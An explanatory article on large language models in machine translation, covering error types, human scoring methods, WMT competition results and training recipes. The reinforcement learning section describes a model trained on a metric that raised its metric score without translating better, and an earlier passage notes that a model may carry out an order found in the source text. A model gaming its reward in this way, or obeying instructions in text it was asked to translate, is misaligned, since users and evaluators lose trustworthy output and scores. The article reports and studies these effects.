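# Machine translation with large language models: quality, remaining errors and high-stakes use

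## What is machine translation, and what kinds of error does it make?

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text or speech from one language into another. People use it to read foreign websites and messages, professional translators correct its drafts, and clinics, courts and asylum offices use it when no interpreter is available. For most of the field's history, developers built systems only to translate. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), the general text-generating networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have largely replaced these systems. LLMs translate better on the whole, but they also make some kinds of error that older systems rarely made.

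The first systems, from the 1950s on, were rule-based. Linguists wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand, and the program used them to analyze the source sentence, translate its words and put them in order. Every exception needed another rule. From around 1990, researchers, first at IBM, replaced the rules with statistics. Their systems used large collections of human-translated sentences to estimate how often a phrase in one language matched a phrase in the other. A second model, built only from text in the target language, scored how natural a string of words was, and the program searched for the translation with the best combined score. The program also tracked which source words it had covered and stopped only when it had covered them all. It could still lose a word, but the typical fault was choppy text, with phrases that fit together poorly.

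### Conventional neural translation

Around 2016 the large online services began to switch to neural networks. A conventional neural machine translation system is a network trained only on pairs of source texts and their translations. It usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token in the source (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers that reflects the token and its neighbors. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Before each new token, it uses a mechanism called attention to compute a weight for every position in the source and take a weighted average of the encoder's lists, so that the parts of the source most relevant to the next token count most. From this average and the tokens already written, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

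The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps. If $x$ is the source and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the words of the translation, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The English sentence "Do not take more than two tablets a day" can be translated into Spanish as "No tome más de dos comprimidos al día". The probability of this translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the English sentence and the Spanish words before it. The first factor is the probability of "No" given the English sentence, and the second is the probability of "tome" given the English sentence and "No". If each of the eight Spanish words had a probability of 0.9, the whole translation would have a probability of about 0.43. The program can't compare all possible sentences this way, so it picks the most likely word at each step, keeps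 a few promising partial translations as it goes, or draws words at random according to their probabilities.

No factor in the product measures whether every source word has a counterpart in the output, and each factor depends on what the decoder has already written. If the decoder starts with "Tome" ("take") instead of "No", the words that follow can all still be likely, because "Tome más de dos comprimidos al día", an instruction to the patient to take more than two tablets a day, is ordinary Spanish.

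### One text instead of two

Most large language models have a decoder but no separate encoder. They are first trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of general text, and sometimes trained further for translation. The user puts the instruction and the source into a single text, the prompt, and the model continues it. The formula is the same, except that $x$ now stands for the whole prompt.

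*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) gives a typical prompt. It first tells the model to act as a professional translator and "output only the translation, with no explanations". It then gives any special instructions for the text, names the two languages and supplies the source text. It ends with the name of the target language and a colon, after which the translation should begin.

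This arrangement lets the model use more context. A prompt can include a glossary, a note on how formal to be, or the whole document around a sentence, whereas conventional systems mostly translated one sentence at a time. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, attached such instructions to the test texts for its 2026 competition and counted a failure to follow them as a translation error. Models differ widely in how much context they can handle. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2025 competition GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents with the paragraph breaks intact. The small model Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 27%, and the organizers had to give it the rest one paragraph at a time.

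The drawback is that only wording and a few special markers now separate the instruction, the source and the translation. A conventional decoder was trained only on translations, but a language model was trained on every sort of continuation, and several of them fit a translation prompt quite well. If the source is a question, an answer is a plausible continuation. If the source contains an order, the model may carry it out. It may also add a remark after the last sentence, or continue in the source language, since most of the prompt is in that language. The instruction to give "only the translation" in the Amsterdam prompt guards against some of this, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

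### Five errors on one sentence

The outputs below are invented, but each shows a type of error that recurs throughout the evidence on machine translation.

| Type | Spanish output | Meaning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No tome más de dos comprimidos al día. | Do not take more than two tablets a day. |
| Mistranslation | No tome más de doce comprimidos al día. | Do not take more than twelve tablets a day. |
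| Omission | Tome más de dos comprimidos al día. | Take more than two tablets a day. |
| Hallucination | No tome más de dos comprimidos al día, con las comidas. | Do not take more than two tablets a day, with meals. |
| Overgeneration | No tome más de dos comprimidos al día. Nota: «comprimidos» es la palabra habitual. | Do not take more than two tablets a day. Note: "comprimidos" is the usual word. |
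| Wrong-language output | Não tome mais de dois comprimidos por dia. | The correct meaning, but in Portuguese |

A mistranslation renders something in the source inaccurately. An omission leaves out source content, here the word "not". A hallucination is translated text with no basis in the source, here the mention of meals. Overgeneration is anything the model writes beyond the translation, such as a comment, explanation or continuation. Wrong-language output is fluent text in a language other than the one requested.

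These types of error can overlap. If the model had added "Keep out of the reach of children", a likely next line in a medicine leaflet, the addition would be both overgeneration, because it comes after the translation has ended, and a hallucination. A reader with only the Spanish could not tell it from the real text. The lost "not" could also be classed as a mistranslation of "do not take".

The type of an error also doesn't determine how much harm it does. A critical error is one that could change what the reader does, with serious consequences. In the table, the twelve tablets and the missing "not" are clearly critical. The note about vocabulary would only puzzle a patient, but it could spoil a label that a pharmacy's software prints without anyone reading it first. Many Spanish speakers would understand the Portuguese, but an untranslated English sentence, which is also wrong-language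 output, is useless to someone who reads no English.

That last type is a known weakness of language models. Kocmi and colleagues ran automatic language detection on the 2025 entries and flagged a system if more than a tenth of its output for a target language seemed to be in a different language. They flagged six systems in Kannada and six in Marathi, where the text was often partly or mostly Hindi. They also flagged thirteen in Serbian written in Latin script, but this seems to have been mainly a detection error, since the detector mistook Serbian for closely related languages. Some smaller models copied long stretches of the English source.

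### Why fluent errors hide

Evaluators have long distinguished adequacy, whether a translation preserves the meaning, from fluency, whether it reads as grammatical text. Anyone who reads the target language can see that a garbled sentence is wrong and ask for help. "Tome más de dos comprimidos al día" ("Take more than two tablets a day") is fluent but has the wrong meaning. To catch the error, a reader has to compare it with the English source or already know the right dose, and people mostly use machine translation because they can't read the source. Neural systems, which choose each word to fit the words before it, make many errors of this kind.

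Fluency can sway even people whose job is to judge translations. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat for the view that a single overall score leans heavily toward fluency. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) offers suggestive evidence from a second look at Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 competition. Crowd workers, asked for an overall impression, had scored a human translation last of nine, but professional translators, who marked every error with the full document in view, put it ahead of all eight machine systems. Fluency can't fully explain the difference, because the crowd workers had also judged against another translation instead of the Chinese source.

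### How people score translations

Freitag and colleagues used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Experts highlight each error, up to five in a passage, and label it by type and severity. A formula then turns the labels into a score. In Freitag and colleagues' version, the penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a trivial punctuation slip and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyze.

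Under these weights, the missing "not" in the tablets example carries a penalty of 5 points, the same as five clumsy phrases. The original MQM standard had a "critical" level for such errors, with a suggested weight of 100, compared with 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues dropped this level because what counts as critical depends on what the text is for, and they expected annotators of general texts to disagree about it. That's reasonable for ranking systems on news articles, but it means readers can learn little from a good average score in such a ranking about how often a system reverses an instruction.

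Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper method that doesn't need MQM specialists. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without naming the type, and use a special tag for missing content. They then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. In an example from Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, a German translation that omitted a speaker's label scored 86, and one that translated "chard" as "lard" scored 17. In their trial on English-to-German output from 2023, ESA annotators typically took 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM annotators.

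With both methods, the number of errors found depends on the annotators. In the same trial, one group of professional MQM annotators found 0.53 errors per passage, while an earlier group had found 3.37 in the same translations. But the new MQM scores and the ESA scores each ranked about 95% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the earlier group had. The annotators also missed obvious errors. As a check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators highlighted the damage 56% of the time and MQM annotators 76%, though the ESA group more often gave the damaged version a lower score, which is what ESA relies on.

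A newer variant shows several translations of the same text side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that annotators who saw three translations at once took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and their scores differed from one another by 17 points on average instead of 20. They also marked slightly fewer errors, so the method seems to help more with comparing translations consistently than with finding errors that annotators would otherwise miss. The guidelines are stricter than before about the failures of language models. Unsupported extra text is always a major error, and a passage in the wrong language scores 0.

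Human evaluation takes time and money, and many researchers skip it. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from leading 2025 conferences and found no human evaluation in 55 of them. Such work relies on automatic scores, many of which compare the output with a reference translation, a human translation of the same text. References can also be faulty. For the 2023 competition, the organizers ordered Hebrew translations from an agency and asked for them to be done from scratch. In *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2023) concluded that the agency had probably delivered corrected machine output.

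### WMT and the arrival of language models

WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference ten years later. For its main competition, or shared task, the organizers collect recent texts that are unlikely to be in the systems' training data. Research teams and companies submit translations within a couple of weeks, and the organizers add output from commercial services and well-known language models. Human annotators then score the translations. Because the test is new each year and people do the final scoring, WMT's reports are the closest thing the field has to a continuous record of translation quality.

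The subtitles of those reports date the shift fairly well. The 2023 subtitle was "LLMs Are Here But Not Quite There Yet". Only two entries used a language model, and Kocmi and colleagues found them strong in most languages, but GPT-4 ranked below encoder-decoder systems from English into Czech and Russian. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Most of the 28 participants used a language model in their system, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, performed best in nine of eleven language pairs.

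In 2025, all but one of the outside entries to WMT used a language model. That year's findings paper was subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organizers had begun to choose difficult source texts because the best systems did too well on ordinary ones for the test to distinguish between them. The 2026 programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a findings paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". WMT had planned for people to score nearly every entry side by side, and would no longer use automatic scores to choose which entries the annotators saw. For many language pairs, it planned to have no human reference translation.

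## How is a large language model made into a translation system?

A language model can translate to some extent before anyone trains it for the task, because the text it learns from contains translations. In 2023 Google researchers Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched the training data of PaLM, a large model whose developers, also at Google, had not deliberately included translation examples. They found more than 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. In small-scale experiments, bilingual text made a substantial difference to translation, though the difference shrank as the models grew. Languages with more monolingual text in the data also had more bilingual text, so PaLM had few translations to learn from in the languages with the least text.

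### Better prompts

The easiest way to improve the output is to add to the prompt. If a user includes a few example sentences with their translations, the model tends to translate in the same manner. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The user can also include a glossary. If it pairs "tablet" with "comprimido", the model should avoid "tableta", which could also mean a tablet computer.

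Models follow such prompts more reliably if they have been trained on similar ones. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere trained its translation model to use glossaries. A language model picked out the names in a text, proposed another valid translation of each, and rewrote the existing translation to match. Cohere then trained its model to prefer the rewritten version when the glossary contained the new terms. The two versions differed only in those terms, so the preference could not depend on anything else. This training would also have rewarded a model for inserting every glossary entry into its output, so for half the documents the team added entries for words that don't occur in the source. The team also worded the translation request in thousands of ways, because training on one fixed phrase had made the model depend on it.

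Very long texts are still hard to translate. Kocmi and colleagues gave each system about 9,900 words of English in a single request. Most of the openly available models scored between 19 and 33 out of 100 on a learned metric (a model trained on human judgments to score translations). Cohere's model scored 49 and the commercial service DeepL scored 57. Lost paragraph breaks may explain some of the low scores, since the team cut each translation into segments and scored them separately.

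### Training on more languages and on translations

To go further, developers have to change the weights. Some start with continued training, which is more of the original next-word prediction, on text chosen for the languages they want the model to translate. The company Unbabel and its academic partners used this method for Tower, a family of translation models, in 2024. They trained Meta's Llama 2 on another 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and translated sentences in ten languages, then taught it to follow translation instructions.

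Next, the developers fine-tune the model by showing it prompts with good translations and adjusting its weights to make those translations more probable. Human translations are expensive, so most of the examples now come from other models. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google's translation research team, 2026) describes this process for TranslateGemma, a set of open models built on Gemma 3. For each language pair, the team sampled a million source passages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each one twice, once by always picking the most likely word and once with some randomness. They kept the passages where the random version scored furthest above the other on MetricX, a learned metric. Gemini then produced 128 translations of each of these passages, and the team trained on the best-scoring ones, up to 10,000 per language pair. For additional languages with little text, they used human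 translations.

Cohere selected its source documents by difficulty. After a first round of fine-tuning, its model made no major errors in more than 90% of the training documents, so random documents would have taught it little. The team discarded the easy documents and trained the model on the rest.

Distillation is training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can also learn the larger one's faults. In *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation*, Kim, Sker and Kim (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to translate news articles into German as training data for a 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model sometimes began with the German for "Here is the translation into German", which they had to delete before training. Training on 20,000 separate sentences and then on 2,000 whole articles gave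 a COMET score of 0.697, compared with 0.618 for the articles alone. This is weak evidence for the order of the stages, because the better model was also trained on eleven times as many examples.

### Learning from a better and a worse translation

Fine-tuning shows the model what to write but never what to avoid. Preference optimization uses pairs of translations of the same source, one better and one worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, build on a version that minimizes this loss:

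$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y_w$ the better translation and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to a translation, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The term with $\sigma$ shrinks as the better translation becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Without it, training could reduce the $\sigma$ term by making both translations improbable, as long as the worse one's probability fell faster.

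One of Wang and colleagues' examples is the sentence "At the time, nearly 100 residents were evacuated from the area." Their starting model translated it into Chinese but left the word "evacuated" in English. GPT-4o-mini translated all of it. Suppose the model in training gives the mixed sentence a probability of 0.002 and the complete one 0.001 (real values for whole sentences are usually far smaller). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used in the paper, the loss is

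$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \times \log 0.5) - \log 0.001 \approx 0.73 + 6.91 = 7.64.$$

If training raises the probability of the complete sentence to 0.005 and lowers that of the mixed one to 0.0005, the loss falls to about 0.58 + 5.30 = 5.88.

All this depends on correctly labelling the better translation. Developers usually choose it using quality estimation, which scores translations automatically without a reference translation. In this case, the learned metric gave 80.08 to the sentence that mixed English and Chinese and 73.88 to the fully translated one, so training on these scores would have taught the model to leave English words in Chinese text.

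To correct this, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check each candidate against the source for missing or invented content. The model gave each candidate one of four labels, with values of 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, and 0.1 for no match. The reward is the metric's score multiplied by the label's value. The mixed sentence, labelled a low partial match, drops to 80.08 × 0.3 = 24.0. The complete sentence, labelled a full match, stays at 73.9 and now has the higher reward.

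The correction is sometimes too small to rank the more complete translation first. In another example, the source is a German instruction to recycle only completely emptied containers. The starting model lost both "only" and "completely" and received a reward of 69.38 × 0.7 = 48.6. GPT-4o-mini's version lost only "completely" and was labelled a full match, but its reward was lower, at 45.5.

On average, the method helped. Wang and colleagues collected eight candidate translations for each source, ranked them mainly by this reward at first, and gave more weight to the model's own confidence as training went on. They paired the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, so that the model also saw subtler errors. Human evaluators then checked 450 translations, chosen to include difficult cases. They judged that 89% of the trained model's translations fully matched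 the source, compared with 73% before training and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

Cohere built its pairs from its own model's mistakes, using the model's draft as the worse translation and a corrected version as the better one. A second model marked the errors in each draft, and a third corrected them. The two models repeated these steps until no major error remained or ten rounds had passed. The team dropped drafts that had no errors.

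### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new translations throughout training, so the examples reflect its current mistakes. A program scores each translation, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring translations more likely. Google's team combined five rewards to train TranslateGemma. MetricX scored each translation as a whole, and a second model marked individual errors so that training could penalize the specific words at fault. The other three rewards measured overlap with Gemini's translation, how natural a language model judged the text to be, and performance on general tasks.

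The automatic scores improved in all 55 languages tested, and professional translators confirmed gains in most of the ten language pairs they checked. They gave the English to Marathi translations an MQM penalty of 3.1, compared with 4.7 for the original Gemma 3 of the same size. The penalty for German barely changed, and the penalty for Japanese to English rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the model mistranslated more names.

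Human translators rated the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma below the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in seven of the ten language pairs, even though TranslateGemma scored better on MetricX. MetricX was one of the rewards used to train TranslateGemma, and a model can learn to score better on a metric without translating any better.

Cohere published a score for its system after each of five training stages. A language model assigned the scores by judging the system's output on the 2025 WMT test. The score was 71.3 after general fine-tuning, 76.2 after fine-tuning focused on translation, and 80.1 after preference optimization. Reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge, left the average at 80.0. It made translations more accurate in general but worse in a few low-resource languages that the judge handled poorly. A last, light round of preference optimization, meant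 to repair those languages, raised the score to 81.8.

The published recipes share most of their steps. Tower relied more than the others on continued training. Google went straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, while Cohere got large gains from training on preference pairs and no average gain from reinforcement learning. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reports extensive tests of the company's translation models but gives no training recipe, so nobody outside the company can tell which steps produced the results.

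### Choosing among several drafts

A model that draws its words at random can give a different translation each time. Developers can use this after training by generating several drafts and keeping one. The simplest method is reranking, in which a metric or another model scores every draft and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead picks the draft that agrees most with the others. If $C$ is the set of drafts and $u$ measures how similar two of them are, the choice is

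$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y').$$

The idea is that a mistake in one draft is unlikely to recur in the others. Suppose a model translates "Do not take more than two tablets a day" three times. Draft A is "No tome más de dos comprimidos al día", draft B is the same but with "pastillas" for "comprimidos", and draft C is A without the "No". If similarity is measured by shared characters, A and C might score 0.9, A and B 0.7, and B and C 0.6. Each draft's total similarity to the other two is then 1.6 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.5 for C. The method picks A, which is correct, but it ranks the dangerous C above the harmless B. If most drafts had dropped the "No", it would probably have picked one of those.

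The University of Amsterdam's 2026 WMT entry used a tournament to choose among drafts from two language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes how Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text eight times, with each attempt meant to improve on the one before. Gemini then compared each model's drafts in pairs, reading every pair in both orders because language models sometimes favor whichever text comes first. The best draft from each model was then compared with all the drafts from the other in the same way. Each source text required 16 translations and 142 comparisons.

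The Amsterdam team had tested the judge on 2025 translations with known human scores. With eight candidates per text, it picked the one humans had scored highest 36% of the time for English to Russian and 20% for English to Chinese. This is better than random choice, which would be right about 12.5% of the time, but the judge still missed the best draft in most cases.

Other systems divide the work among "agents", which are often the same model with different instructions. In Cohere's optional agent mode, the model drafts a translation, marks the errors in it and then edits it. On the 2026 WMT test, this raised an automatic judge's score from 83.6 to 84.4, but lowered the share of glossary terms translated as requested from 89.7% to 87.9%, perhaps because the editing step undid some of them. Cohere left the agent mode out of its competition entry.

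### Thinking mode

Many language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This helps a great deal in mathematics, but the evidence that it helps in translation is mixed.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on nine language pairs with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the average score of all four. Claude 4 Opus fell from 80.4 to 80.1, and DeepSeek-R1 from 78.7 to 74.9. When thinking, the models tended to split the source into segments and translate each in turn, rarely reconsidering a choice. The researchers counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs that a model was considering another option, and three of the four models used them at most about once every ten texts.

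They then trained a Cohere model on 28,000 examples of more useful reasoning, which consisted of drafting a translation, checking its meaning and then polishing its style. The model's average score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. But training on the same final translations without the reasoning raised the score to 81.5, so nearly all of the gain came from the translations.

A model's written reasoning may not control its translation very closely. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) looked for faulty steps in a model's reasoning as it translated from English into seven languages, then removed or corrected them and let the model continue. Small corrections had little effect on the translation. Stronger ones, which included supplying the right answer, fixed more of the errors but had mixed effects on overall quality.

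Tencent's tests of newer models suggest the opposite. The Hunyuan team ran ten models with and without thinking, and all ten scored higher with it. The table gives the scores of four of them under two automatic scoring methods, averaged over four groups of tests.

| Model | Main score, thinking off | Main score, thinking on | Second score, thinking off | Second score, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
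| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3 | 94.1 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.0 | 92.1 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.0 | 91.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9 | 84.8 | 75.7 | 77.8 |

The gain from thinking is consistent in direction, but its size depends heavily on the judge. The main score averages the verdicts of two models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also being evaluated. It ranked first by that score but fourth by a second scoring method. The largest gains were between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, where the two methods sometimes disagreed completely. With thinking, Gemma 4 31B went from 50.7 to 73.1 on the main score, but from 55.4 to 55.3 on the second.

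Neither Rajaee and colleagues nor the Hunyuan team used human evaluators to check the effect of thinking. Rajaee and colleagues also relied on a single learned metric, and such metrics now agree with human judgment less than language-model evaluators do. Thinking probably helps current models somewhat, but nobody yet knows by how much.

In the Hunyuan team's comparisons, having a model write out its reasoning before translating ("thinking") typically multiplied its computation by anything from a few times to more than ten. The team estimated the computation for a translation as twice the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens written. Their largest model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token, so a 100-token translation takes about 0.6 trillion operations. If the same model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need 11 times as many operations.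 Without thinking, the team's own model averaged 88.5 on the main score and 81.9 on the second, ahead of every other model they ran without thinking. On the second score, it was also within a point of most of the thinking models in the table.

### Making models smaller

A model that fits on one ordinary graphics card or a phone is cheaper to run and lets users keep confidential text on their own machines. In *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, Gowda, Gaido and colleagues compared systems from 13 teams on the same hardware. Most teams started from Gemma 3 12B, which takes 22.7 GiB of storage.

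The safest method was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. The best 4-bit versions took up 6.0 to 6.6 GiB and scored within about a point of the original on a 100-point quality-estimation scale. Methods that removed parts of the network or replaced them with simpler approximations did far worse. One such model's score for Czech-to-German translation fell from 56 to 32, although the model was almost twice the size of the 4-bit versions.

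Compressing a model doesn't always make it faster. A standard 8-bit version produced 393 characters a second, compared with 735 for the uncompressed original. With software written specially for the task, a Microsoft team's 8-bit version reached 5,591. Reranking, in which the model generated four drafts and the best was kept, slowed the same team's 4-bit model from 4,890 characters a second to 2,210 but raised its English-to-Arabic score from 62.1 to 64.3. Another team's minimum Bayes risk version was about five times slower than its plain version and scored 1.3 points higher in Arabic.

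A better starting model could matter more than the compression method. The newer Gemma 4 12B, reduced to 4 bits, outscored the uncompressed Gemma 3 in all three language pairs. The Latvian company Tilde distilled a 30-billion-parameter model to 15 billion parameters and then to 8 billion. Its smallest version, at 5.3 GiB, also outscored the uncompressed Gemma 3 for Czech to German.

These scores all came from metrics, which gave at least one odd result. A version of Gemma 3 with a quarter of some layers removed scored 70.7 for Arabic, compared with 61.5 for the original, while MetricX rated it slightly worse. Losses were also uneven when the Hunyuan team reduced its models to 4-bit precision. The largest model lost less than half a point on every test, but the smallest lost up to 2.6 points, mostly in low-resource and minority languages and in following instructions.

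### What the public services run

The large translation services have moved toward language models, though they disclose few details. DeepL announced in July 2024 that it was introducing a language model specialized for translation, at first for a few languages. In 2025 Microsoft's translation service for developers began offering OpenAI's GPT-4o models as an alternative to its conventional neural system, which remained the default. In December 2025 Google said it was bringing Gemini to text translation in Google Translate, starting with English and about twenty other languages.

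Such announcements don't show which system translates a given sentence today, because a company can use different models for different languages, or for free and paying users, and can change them without notice. Google's translation researchers built TranslateGemma and a Microsoft team entered the compression task, but neither publication describes the companies' live translation services.

Outsiders can only test a translation service's output. When Kocmi and colleagues supplied glossaries, Google Translate used the requested term 38% of the time and DeepL 48%, while most of the language models they prompted directly used it more than 80% of the time. The difference may come from how the services accept a glossary. DeepL did best on the very long document, but Cohere's team noted that they couldn't tell whether it had split the text before translating it.

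## How much better have translations become?

WMT changes the texts, languages and annotators every year, so an average score of 85 in 2026 may reflect better or worse translations than an 85 in 2024. Fair comparisons are between systems that translated the same texts and were scored by the same annotators. In such comparisons, the best language models beat older systems by a wide margin. In many language pairs, annotators have also scored them above translations that WMT ordered from professional agencies, but that result is easier to misread.

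### The 2025 competition

Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems in their report on the 2025 competition. Research teams and companies submitted 36, and the organizers added 20 language models, one conventional network and three online translation services that they did not name. People scored the output for 16 language pairs.

To find hard texts, the organizers used a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how badly systems will translate it. They kept the news, social media and speech documents that it predicted would be translated worst. For English news they took only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reporting. The annotators then scored only the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Translations of ordinary text would probably have scored higher.

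Most of the annotators were professional translators or linguists, but for some languages the organizers relied on students or on skilled bilinguals from a paid crowd. The annotators used the 0–100 ESA scale for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. For each pair, the organizers then used a statistical test to group the systems, so that systems in different groups differed by more than chance would explain.

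Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Fifteen pairs also had a human translation, which the annotators scored like any other entry. The human translation reached the top group in six of those pairs, and Gemini matched or beat it in ten. The table gives the ESA scores for nine pairs. A dash means nobody scored the service by hand.

| Language pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Online service B | Human translation |
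|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 89.5 | – | 82.8 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | – | 70.5 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | – | 84.5 |
| English to Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | – | 82.1 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
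| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 1.7 | 78.5 |

Some much smaller models came close to Gemini. Algharb, which has 14 billion parameters, won English to Chinese with a score of 88.4. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion, scored 87.1 for English to Czech, less than two points behind Gemini. Automatic scores had overrated it, placing it first in almost every language pair.

For most passages, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best system for a language was uneven and often scored lower.

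### Language models and the online services

Of the three online services, only service B appears in the human rankings, and only for six language pairs. The organizers could have people score about 18 systems per pair, and they chose most of those by automatic score. Service B therefore probably ranks better in those six pairs than it would in the others.

Even there, it trailed the best language model every time. The gap was under 4 points in Serbian and 8 in Japanese, but 19 in Estonian, 26 in Icelandic and 28 in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The score of 1.7 for Egyptian Arabic is probably the result of using the wrong variety of Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues noticed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect.

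However, Service B outscored Claude 4, a well-known language model, in Estonian (60.2 to 53.0) and Icelandic (51.8 to 47.8). Because the service is anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether it was also running on a language model by then.

NLLB, a conventional network that Meta released in 2022 to cover 200 languages, offers a clearer comparison with the older technology. On the same texts, NLLB scored 24.1 in Icelandic and Gemini scored 77.6. In Serbian, they scored 53.5 and 94.2. Meta built NLLB for breadth, so a conventional system made for one language pair might have done better, but that is unlikely to account for all of a 40- or 50-point gap.

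More recently, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score translations of the 2026 competition texts. DeepL averaged 81.4, about the same as the open models Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 (both 81.6), while Google Translate averaged 68.2. Cohere's own model scored highest of the systems tested, at 83.6. That result deserves some suspicion because Cohere ran the test, but the company had no obvious reason to favor DeepL over Google.

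### Why speech is hard

Speech had the lowest scores in 2025. The organizers cut clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and gave participants the audio and automatic transcripts, which contained mistakes. If a transcript had "fifty" where the speaker said "fifteen", a system that worked from it would translate the wrong number, and an annotator watching the video would mark an error. For English to Russian, the best score was 77.0 on speech, compared with 83.6 on news and 94.8 on fiction. For English to Estonian, the corresponding scores were 71.0, 83.0 and 96.8.

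Fiction's place at the top is surprising, since literary translation has a reputation as the hardest kind. Kocmi and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had too few stories to select the difficult ones, and the English test consisted of two chapters by an amateur writer. Annotators who look for errors may also give a high score to a translation that has none, even if it has lost the author's voice. A score of 95 for fiction therefore doesn't mean a publisher would print the translation.

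### The 2026 results

Under the plan that WMT (2026) published for the latest competition, annotators would see progressively fewer translations from the weaker systems and would judge translations of spoken texts against the original video alone. WMT also encouraged translators preparing the human references to start from machine output.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the released human judgments for 16 language pairs and 44 systems, including the team's own, PseudoRef. The team built PseudoRef to test whether machine output could stand in for human references. Seven models translated each document under several prompts, and the team used automatic quality scores to pick one translation.

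In their analysis, human translation from scratch ranked first whether they averaged the scores by segment or by document. A segment is a single item on the annotator's screen, such as a paragraph or a line of software text. Human post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output, ranked eighth by one method and second by the other.

The leading machine systems had similar scores. On the segments that Kanojia and colleagues compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged nearly 83, and three competition entries, TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen, were within about two points of it. The University of Amsterdam's entry used other models to produce 16 drafts of each text and made 142 comparisons to choose among them, but still scored between 1.5 and 3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

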